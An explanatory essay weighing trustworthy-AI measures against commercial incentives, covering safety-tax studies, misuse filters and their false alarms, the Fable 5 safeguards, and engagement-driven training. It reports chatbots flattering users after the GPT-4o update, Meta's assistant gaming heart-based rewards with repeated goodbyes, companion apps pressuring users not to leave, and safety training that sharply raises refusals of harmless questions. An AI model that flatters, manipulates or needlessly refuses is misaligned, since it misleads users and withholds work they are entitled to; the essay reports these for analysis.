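# Trustworthy AI and commercial incentives: where they conflict, where they agree, and whether early regulation helps

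## Trust, trustworthiness and how AI companies earn money

In policy and research, trustworthy AI means artificial intelligence systems that people have good reason to rely on because they are safe, fair and secure, protect private data, and can be challenged when they fail. The term applies to products as different as a program that ranks job applicants and a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Companies build most of these systems, and they decide how much testing, safeguarding and disclosure to do while competing for users, customers and capital. A *trust measure* is any test, safeguard, disclosure, audit or certificate meant to make a system more trustworthy or to show that it is. Some trust measures help a company sell its product, while others slow the product down or protect people who will never buy it. Whether the pursuit of profit favours trustworthy AI or works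 against it therefore depends a good deal on the measure and on how the company earns its money.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done*, the computer scientist Alglave (2026) describes a grandmother who has to renew her passport through an AI assistant. The assistant takes a picture of her old passport, looks up which photographs the passport office accepts, fills in the form and sends it off. She *relies* on the assistant as soon as her application depends on it, and she may have no choice if the office has closed its counter. She *trusts* it if she is willing to depend on it even though it could let her down. Alglave borrows a definition from public relations research, where trust is "a willingness to open oneself to risk" by entering a relationship. The assistant is *trustworthy* if it has the qualities that give her good reason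 to depend on it. Such an assistant sends the form only to the passport office, collects only the details the form needs, and gives her a way to correct mistakes.

Reliance, trust and trustworthiness can each occur without the others. A woman with no other way to get a passport may rely on an assistant she distrusts. She may trust a pleasant assistant that doesn't deserve it because it passes her photograph to a data broker. She may also leave a careful assistant unused because a neighbour told her that all such programs are scams. (Some philosophers object that people can only rely on a machine, and that trust belongs to the people and institutions behind it. In AI policy, "trust" usually covers both.) Customers pay to use a product, which means relying on it, and they use it more when they trust it. Trustworthiness costs money to build, and it raises revenue only to the extent that customers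 notice it.

An assistant can be trustworthy in this sense even if nobody has checked it. Engineers often require evidence as well. Alglave quotes a definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under which an entity is trustworthy only when "sufficient evidence exists to support its claimed trustworthiness". An assistant that works flawlessly but has never been tested is trustworthy in the ordinary sense but not in the engineers' sense. A company that wants both has to pay for gathering the evidence as well as for making the assistant work well.

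In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between two terms that, they concede, many people use interchangeably. *Responsible AI* is what a company does internally, such as risk reviews, ethics boards, and procedures for design and release. *Trustworthy AI* refers to results in the world that outsiders can verify. They compare it with buying a car. A buyer who knew that the manufacturer had followed every good practice could trust the car, but nobody can know this from the dealer's word. So buyers rely on safety standards, tests and production certificates, and on the record of what goes wrong once the cars are on the road.

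Papakonstantinou and colleagues use the distinction to support their proposal that independent bodies certify AI systems and that, in high-stakes settings, there be evidence of benefit as well as of the absence of harm. The distinction matters even to someone who doubts the proposal, because a company can follow its internal process in good faith and still sell a system that hurts people. Process is also the easier of the two to advertise. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, described "ethics washing", in which businesses, armed forces and public administrations talk about ethics to protect their image and carry on as before.

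### The two standard lists and the measures under them

Much of the vocabulary of trustworthy AI comes from two public documents. In 2019 an expert group of the European Union published guidelines that, in Müller's summary, called for lawful, ethical and technically robust AI and set out seven requirements. In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy systems: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the rest. A medical program that gives wrong diagnoses is not trustworthy, even if it is private and well documented. The European guidelines were also voluntary, and binding rules came later, with the EU AI Act.

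The table lists the European requirements alongside their closest NIST equivalents and the practical measures that support them. The grouping is rough because several measures serve more than one aim.

| EU requirement (2019) | Nearest NIST characteristic (2023) | Trust measures |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | No separate item | Monitoring; human approval before a system acts |
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | Training for safe behaviour; misuse filters; monitoring |
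| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy protection |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Documentation |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Fairness tests |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No separate item | No standard technical measure |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Outside audit; documentation |

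Training for safe behaviour changes the model itself. People, or another model working from written rules, rate sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model so that answers like the highly rated ones become more likely and others, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, become less likely. A misuse filter is a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks those in forbidden categories. Developers often use both because the filter may still block a user who gets around the model's training.

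Privacy protections range from removing names and encrypting records to *differential privacy*, in which the holder of a data set adds calibrated random noise to every answer computed from it. Under the standard definition, a randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible answers, Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. This means that any answer is almost equally likely whether or not a given person is in the data. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but noisier answers. Few other trust measures come with such an exact guarantee. Fairness tests, for instance, compare a system's results across groups, such as how often a hiring program rejects qualified women and qualified men, and the tester has to choose which comparison to use.

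The remaining measures produce evidence. Developers publish "model cards" or "system cards", which describe how a system behaved in tests and where it is weak. Monitoring continues after release because, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out, a pre-release test captures only one moment, while the system's inputs and uses keep changing. Outside auditors test the system or inspect the company's records, with as much access as the company or the law allows.

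The table has no standard measure for effects on society as a whole. Nearly all the techniques examine one system at a time, which makes such effects hard to find. Engineers also cannot supply everything in the other rows. Alglave proposes ten "trust pillars" for the passport case, including a practical way for the grandmother to contest a rejection and have an error corrected. Alglave notes that such redress needs legal support, and that accountability needs an organisation to take responsibility.

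### Four ways to charge for AI

AI companies earn money mainly through subscriptions, metered access, business contracts and advertising. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee. Metered customers pay for each *token* (a fragment of text a few characters long) that the model reads or writes. Business contracts usually combine a price list with terms on volume and duration. Advertisers pay to reach users, who may pay nothing.

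The two largest independent developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, draw on different mixes of revenue. Anthropic earned $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about $13.1 billion of it from business customers who pay by usage, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, which cites the prospectus the company filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, counts 11,900 customers above $100,000 and found no mention of advertising in the prospectus. OpenAI sells advertising in ChatGPT. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said advertising revenue was running at $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The higher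 rate may not last, and even then advertising would be about 6% of OpenAI's revenue, which was running at roughly $50 billion a year in November.

Each way of charging makes different conduct profitable. Under a flat subscription, an extra hour of conversation uses computing power and brings in no extra revenue that month, though it may keep the customer from cancelling. When a company charges by usage, the extra hour brings in revenue, but the customer is usually a business that can compare the bill with the work it got. Advertising income grows with *engagement*, meaning how much and how often people use a product, whether or not they benefit. Müller described the same arrangement on the older internet, where users gave up their data in exchange for "free" services and companies competed to hold their attention. A buyer who signs a large contract, by contrast, can ask for privacy terms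 or an audit as a condition of signing.

### Why advance spending creates pressure to release

A *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable models of its time, has to secure computing power long before it knows how much revenue a model will bring in. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to research and develop future models.

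Anthropic has committed to spending far more than it currently takes in. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. (The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares and had risen in value.) The company has committed to about $895.4 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Of this, $70 billion is due within twelve months, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion in a year, which is less than the amount due in the next twelve months, and would need about thirteen years of revenue to cover the full commitment.

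Customers have not committed to spending on that scale. Kahn writes that Anthropic must pay much of the money regardless of its usage, while many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue still to come, and it has been offering discounts to customers who commit to fixed minimum spending over several years. The company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

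AI companies earn money mainly from new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Delaying a model would lose less revenue than that figure suggests, because many customers who move from Anthropic's old model to its new one would otherwise have stayed with the old one for a while. But they can move just as easily to a rival's model. A company that holds back a finished model for two more months of safety tests keeps paying for its data centres and risks losing customers to whoever released first.

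Price competition adds to the strain. Nolan reports that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. OpenAI had also cut prices aggressively, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its adjusted operating loss for the third quarter was $10.9 billion, larger than its revenue, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The two companies count sales through partners differently, so their revenues are not strictly comparable. By the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue had been flat for two months, and its quarterly performance was running nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

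*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that more than $7 trillion will be spent on scaling AI over five years. Mills infers that frontier developers will have to profit from this investment and therefore outpace their competitors. The inference leaves out some opposing incentives, although Mills also reports the view that the threat of civil or criminal liability gives companies a reason to make their products safe.

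Anthropic, for one, could afford to hold a model back for a time. It had $146.6 billion in liquid funds at the end of September, and it would have shown a third-quarter operating profit without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Its legal form also gives its directors some freedom to hold a model back. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). This duty leaves open how much profit to give up. The company nonetheless warned investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Ortutay, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026).

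### Four questions to ask of a trust measure

Whether a company under this pressure has a commercial reason to adopt a given trust measure depends on four questions. The first is what the company must spend or give up. A misuse filter uses computing power on every request and sometimes refuses a customer's legitimate one, whereas a system card mainly requires staff time and candour. The second is whether anyone pays for the measure. A bank may pay more for a system that keeps its records confidential, but it is unlikely to pay more for one that refuses to help strangers write malicious software.

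A company's commercial incentive to adopt a safety measure depends partly on whether rivals can skip it and who bears the harm if it is missing. If one developer filters requests and another does not, customers annoyed by the filter can switch, unless a law or a large buyer demands the same of both. When a company loses its customers' data, the customers know whom to blame and can leave. When a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the patients are neither buyer nor seller, and economists call such harm an *externality*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote at that length about dangers to its shareholders but said little about the risks to everyone else. Securities law requires a company to disclose only the risks to shareholders.

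## What trust measures cost a product

Making an AI system safer can hurt the product in four ways. The model may lose some of its general ability, the product may refuse harmless requests, the safeguards may use extra computing power, and the work may delay the release. Developers can often reduce one of these problems by accepting more of another. A crude filter, for example, is quick to build but blocks more harmless requests than a precise one.

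### The safety tax

Training for safe behaviour adjusts the same internal numbers, or *parameters*, that a model uses to solve equations and write code. A change meant to produce refusals can therefore damage other skills. Researchers call the damage the *safety tax* or *alignment tax*, and Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give it a formal definition. Let J(θ) be the average score of a model with parameters θ on harmless reasoning tasks such as mathematics and programming. If θ₀ stands for the parameters before safety training and θ for those afterwards, the tax is

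T = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ)).

A model whose score falls from 60 to 50 has paid ten points, and one whose score rises has paid nothing.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how much capability safety training removes from *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They trained s1.1-32B, a public 32-billion-parameter model, for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. In one version of the data, each refusal followed a short, fixed line of thought. In the other, SafeChain, the examples contained long chains of reasoning. The researchers then tested the model on competition mathematics, a broader set of mathematics problems and graduate-level science, and had a second model judge its answers to 1,000 harmful questions it had not seen.

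Before safety training, s1.1-32B averaged 63.40% on the reasoning tests and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of the harmful questions. Training on the short refusals cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but it also lowered the reasoning score by 30.91 points, to 32.49%. The ordinary model from which s1.1-32B was built scored 40.76%, so ten minutes of safety training on eight processors had erased everything the model gained on these tests from learning to reason. Training on SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by only 7.09 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the harmful questions.

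The loss of ability relative to the gain in safety varied a good deal between models. One derived from the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1 lost about one point on the science test after SafeChain training, and its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Another, LIMO32B, lost eight points on the same test and became no safer.

### A law or a defect of method?

Huang and colleagues described a seemingly "unavoidable trade-off", though they limited the claim to models that learn reasoning first and safety second. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) later found that much of the loss was avoidable. They suspected that the wording of the safety examples was the problem. Other models or people usually write these examples, so training on them pulls a model towards an unfamiliar style as well as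 towards refusal. The team had the model reword each example, kept the original wherever the rewording rambled, and trained the model on the resulting set. With the same model and the same refusals, the loss fell from 39.3 points to 9.1.

They also found that reasoning declined more when the examples differed more from the model's own way of writing, and that as few as ten examples could produce effective refusals. If ten are enough, the model could probably already distinguish harmful requests, and much of the damage from longer training comes with little added safety.

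Sun and colleagues changed the training step itself. At each step their method computes a direction of adjustment that would improve safety, g_s, and another that would improve reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, the method removes the part of the safety adjustment that points against reasoning:

g̃_s = g_s − [min(0, ⟨g_s, g_r⟩) / ‖g_r‖²] g_r.

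A very small step along the corrected direction no longer lowers the reasoning score. Real steps are larger, so the score can still drop as training continues, and the paper proves an upper bound on that drop. The method also mixes ordinary reasoning problems into the safety training.

| Study and model size | Safety training | Ability, before → after | Tax (points) | Safety result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
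| Huang and colleagues, 32 billion | Short refusals | 63.40 → 32.49 | 30.91 | Harmful answers 60.4% → 0.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, 32 billion | SafeChain | 63.40 → 56.31 | 7.09 | Harmful answers 60.4% → 30.8% |
| Xie and colleagues, 7 billion | Short refusals | 57.8 → 18.5 | 39.3 | Harmful answers 55.1% → 1.2% |
| Xie and colleagues, 7 billion | The same refusals, reworded by the model | 57.8 → 48.7 | 9.1 | Harmful answers 55.1% → 1.9% |
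| Sun and colleagues, 7 billion | Corrected training steps | 65.50 → 64.82 | 0.68 | Safety score 44.03 → 92.80 |

The three teams used different ability tests, so only rows from the same study are strictly comparable. But a loss that shrinks by three quarters when the model rewords its own training examples looks much more like a flaw in the method than something unavoidable. The losses also seem small in models of commercial size. When Sun and colleagues applied their method to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, its score on a broad knowledge test fell by 1.34 points.

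I would still hesitate to call the problem solved.

 

The 7-billion-parameter model's average barely changed, but its score on one programming test fell from 39.76 to 33.73, a drop offset by gains elsewhere. The model also wrongly refused more harmless questions. On a set that included many worded to resemble dangerous ones, it refused 4.67% before safety training and 47.67% afterwards. Extra training on harmless questions reduced the figure only to 22.33%. (The ability score in the table appears to belong to the version that refused 47.67%, since the safety scores match.) Everyday questions would trigger fewer refusals. But the formula for the tax counts only performance on reasoning tasks, so a method can bring the tax close to zero and still leave customers with a less useful product.

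### Removing an ability on purpose

If an ability is itself dangerous, making a model safe means losing that ability, however good the training methods are. The Chinese company Moonshot faced this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026 as an *open-weight* model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. Moonshot cannot recall a downloaded copy or filter the requests its new owner makes, so any protection it wants to give the public has to be built into the model.

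Moonshot noticed during training that its model was getting better at exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later practice stage. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared the result with a version trained with both, using a test that requires working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel.

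*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the hacking tasks, compared with 90.5% for the uncut version and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3. DeepSeek's competing V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so the cut put Moonshot's model behind a direct rival it would otherwise have beaten. Security firms that test their own systems might care about that, but most programmers probably won't, because the released model scored 65.7% on a general test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. However, the uncut and released versions were compared only on attacks, so we can't tell from this comparison how much ordinary coding ability the model lost.

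Maier points out that the safety gain was also modest. Removing the obvious material lowered the score by only 9.5 points, and a model that solves 81% of such tasks is still a capable attacker. A larger reduction might have required removing some of the general coding data, which customers would notice.

### What filters cost in computing and false alarms

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can leave the ability in place and screen the traffic instead. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its *Constitutional Classifiers*, filters that learn from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that in automated tests of the first version, the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safeguards fell from 86% to 4.4%. The accompanying paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports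 that the filters required 23.7% more computing. On 5,000 conversations from ordinary users, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant.

Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If all of that had gone on computing, and the first filter had screened all customer traffic, the extra 23.7% would have come to about $570 million.

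The successor adds about 1% to computing costs, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, or $24 million on the same assumptions. It uses less computing than the earlier system because it works in two stages. A detector that needs very little computing checks the model's internal activity during every exchange and sends only the suspicious exchanges to a more powerful filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the new system refused 0.05% of real traffic and resisted attacks better than the earlier one.

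False alarms are harder to get rid of because harmful requests are so rare. Take an invented service that receives one billion requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones. Of the 10,000 harmful requests, the filter stops 9,500 and misses 500. Of the 999,990,000 harmless requests, it blocks about 4 million. The share of alarms that are correct is

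9,500 / (9,500 + 3,999,960) ≈ 0.24%,

or one in about 420. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would still leave 500,000 wrongly blocked requests a day, some 53 for every correct alarm. For half the alarms to be correct, the filter could block only about one harmless request in 105,000.

The commercial effect of false alarms depends on who sends the requests. A person who asks ten questions a day would get a false alarm about every 25 days at the 0.4% rate, and about every 200 days at 0.05%. If a software agent makes 500 requests to finish one job, and false alarms occur at random, 87% of such jobs would have at least one at the higher rate and 22% at the lower. In practice, false alarms mostly affect people whose legitimate work resembles prohibited work, such as biologists and security engineers, who may be among the customers who most need a capable model.

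### Claude Fable 5 and the choice between refusing and waiting

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, could give real help to someone building a biological weapon or attacking a computer network, so Anthropic used filters to screen requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The filters also covered attempts to copy the model's abilities and work on developing frontier models. When a filter flagged a request, the system usually passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A customer who gets a weaker answer loses less than one who gets none, but may have chosen Fable because Opus was not good enough.

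*Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the switch happening after basic questions about cancer. It also cites Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch, which leaves up to one session in twenty where the customer did not get Fable throughout. (A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't comparable with the refusal rates above.)

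Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries, because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Over the following weeks, its staff consulted experts, rewrote the filter's rules to allow harmless uses and retrained it. By August, the company had cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. Researchers in virology, toxicology and molecular design still got the weaker model, so Fable remained unusable for professional drug development.

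Anthropic also tried to avoid both delay and false alarms by hiding one of the filters. Users who asked for help developing frontier models weren't told when the filter affected their answers. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, the company reasoned that a visible filter takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and quicker to build, with very few false alarms. Hiding the filter saved time but reduced users' trust in the answers. After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic made the filter visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

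Customers may have to pay for requests that are wrongly blocked. Anthropic charges for some requests that its filters stop before the model writes anything, including those in biology, to make coordinated attacks on the filters expensive. It says it charges in the categories where false alarms are rarest. The filters also hindered outside testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable because it refused or rerouted some of their test questions.

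Weak safeguards can cost sales too. Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on Fable and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5, after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's filters. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the researchers had obtained only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The company still trained a stricter filter, which flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. General access to Fable returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had lost nearly three weeks of sales of its newest product. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch, and a developer that had spent less might have faced a longer suspension.

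### Holding a model back

By the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced that the company had halted the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim is to make sure safety and security keep up with the pace of development. Anthropic separately delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. The models already on sale remain available, so the halt costs little at first. The cost grows as those models age and competitors release better ones, because Anthropic depends on recent models for most of its revenue.

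Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose on news of the halt, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have thought that the halt made a costly accident less likely, or that Anthropic could afford it. A single day's share price is weak evidence either way, and it doesn't show how customers will behave if the halt lasts for months.

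In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the halt, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Amodei also describes a return on the sacrifice, saying that recruits who choose Anthropic for a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take an interest in the practice. Customers sometimes have a similar effect, Amodei writes. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but it is plausible for recruitment, where a few hundred researchers can matter a great deal to a developer. The claim about customers is weaker, and Amodei makes it more cautiously.

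### Measures that improve the product

Some trust measures do a product no net harm, because the same work also improves it. The best-known case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. Its predecessor, GPT-3, had learned to continue text, so it often responded to an instruction with similar text instead of carrying it out. OpenAI corrected this by training the model with human ratings of sample answers, a method developers also use to train models to behave safely.

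Human evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model was much cheaper to run, so OpenAI gained a better product and the prospect of lower costs from a technique that safety researchers had helped to develop. The InstructGPT models also made up facts less often. They scored lower on some standard language tests, a loss known as an alignment tax, but OpenAI removed most of it by mixing some of the original training text back in. OpenAI soon made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying customers.

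Reliability is the clearest current example of a quality that helps both safety and sales. Alongside its coding results, Moonshot advertised that Kimi K3.1 Pro makes fewer false claims than its predecessor, with a rate of 8.3% against 23.4% on a test of deliberately difficult questions. A business that uses a model to analyse company accounts has to find and correct the model's errors, so fewer errors mean less work. Moonshot evidently expects buyers to value this, though an advertised improvement is weaker evidence of demand than a higher price would be.

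Reliability is profitable because errors usually hurt the customer, whereas a filter against biological weapons protects other people. Training on human feedback rewards whatever the raters like, and people tend to like being agreed with. The training that made InstructGPT more useful can therefore also produce *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

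## When pleasing users conflicts with serving them

A company that runs a chatbot finds out within seconds whether a user liked an answer, but seldom whether the answer helped. OpenAI trained InstructGPT using ratings from people it had hired. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users gets free feedback whenever someone taps a thumbs-up, sends another message or comes back the next day. A developer that trains on these reactions can improve its own measures of success while the chatbot's advice gets worse.

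### How approval becomes a training signal

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta trained its assistant, Meta AI, on one such reaction. Users can hold a finger on a reply and add a heart, which they do for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts partly because they went together with loyalty. When the share of hearted replies on a new user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. (This is a correlation, and people who already liked the assistant may simply have given more hearts.)

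The team then collected a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a small model to estimate the probability that a given reply would earn one. This *reward model* was used to grade the chatbot during further training. The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, and the training made replies like the highest-scoring one more likely. Two other reward models, built on expert raters' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety.

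A user might ask such a chatbot about a plan to open a café. One reply praises the plan, and another points out that it leaves out the rent. If people tend to give hearts to praise, the reward model scores the first reply higher, and thousands of similar comparisons make the chatbot more flattering, even if nobody at the company intends it. The reward model gets no data on whether the café survived, and Meta's was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also gave justified refusals lower scores, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal.

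Training on what happens to the café instead would be hard. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this a credit-assignment problem because the developer learns the outcome months later, if at all, and many things besides the one reply contributed to it. Developers therefore train on reactions, which are immediate and plentiful.

### Meta's test on real users

Meta randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight the training gave to hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

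| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Both retrained versions sounded more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The version with the most weight on hearts also began saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving, because users often give a heart to a warm farewell. Replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average reply to get one. When one user typed gibberish, the chatbot answered with one farewell after another.

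Meta reports a 16% loss of helpfulness, but a percentage means little on a scale with no natural zero. Under the formula used to train the helpfulness model, if two replies' scores differ by d, an expert would prefer the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + e^−d). The average gap here was 0.25, so experts would prefer the original chatbot's reply 56% of the time, which is a real but modest loss. The score is only a model's estimate of expert opinion, and the test did not track what happened to the users.

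The version with weight 0.1 gained hearts without the repetitive goodbyes, so careful tuning helps. But the team could tell which version was better only because it also scored helpfulness and read the conversations. A manager who looked only at hearts would have released the worst of the three. Across ten earlier versions, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with actual changes in the rate of hearts. Han and colleagues suggest using the model to block releases that users would like less, but add that it needs other checks because on its own it mostly rewards a positive tone.

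### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account describes no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

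Before the release, the model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off, but the company released it on the strength of the other results. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet none of its release tests measured it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, has a whole section against sycophancy.

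The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, admitted that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The later account added that OpenAI was building sycophancy tests into its release process and would block a launch over a model's behaviour even when user ratings were good. That commitment addresses the actual mistake. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction is a weaker remedy, because a person can be satisfied for a year with a chatbot that gives bad advice.

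Users kept complaining after the withdrawal. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit in the second half of 2025. Some users still found that ChatGPT agreed with everything. Anderson and colleagues note that users also complained when the assistant became cold. OpenAI reversed the April update within days, which suggests that blatant flattery is bad for business. The company would probably have kept a milder version that users enjoyed and testers didn't notice.

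### Chatbots that won't say goodbye

Companion apps sell friendship, romance or support from an artificial character, and they earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what six popular apps do when a user tries to leave. In each of 200 conversations per app, the researchers sent a goodbye after four exchanges. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, hints of a secret or some other emotional pressure. (The paper's abstract speaks of "real farewells", but GPT-4o played the user.)

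The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies. Advertising alone does not explain the pattern, because Chai carried advertisements and had the lowest rate of the five. All five sold premium extras, and Flourish did not. The audit also can't show whether the companies wanted this behaviour. A character that imitates a jealous lover from fiction might plead with the user even if nobody trained it to.

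The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 US adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

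| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 15.9 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 97.8 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Pretends to hold the user back | 63.3 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Demands an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43.1 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Says it needs the user | 41.7 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

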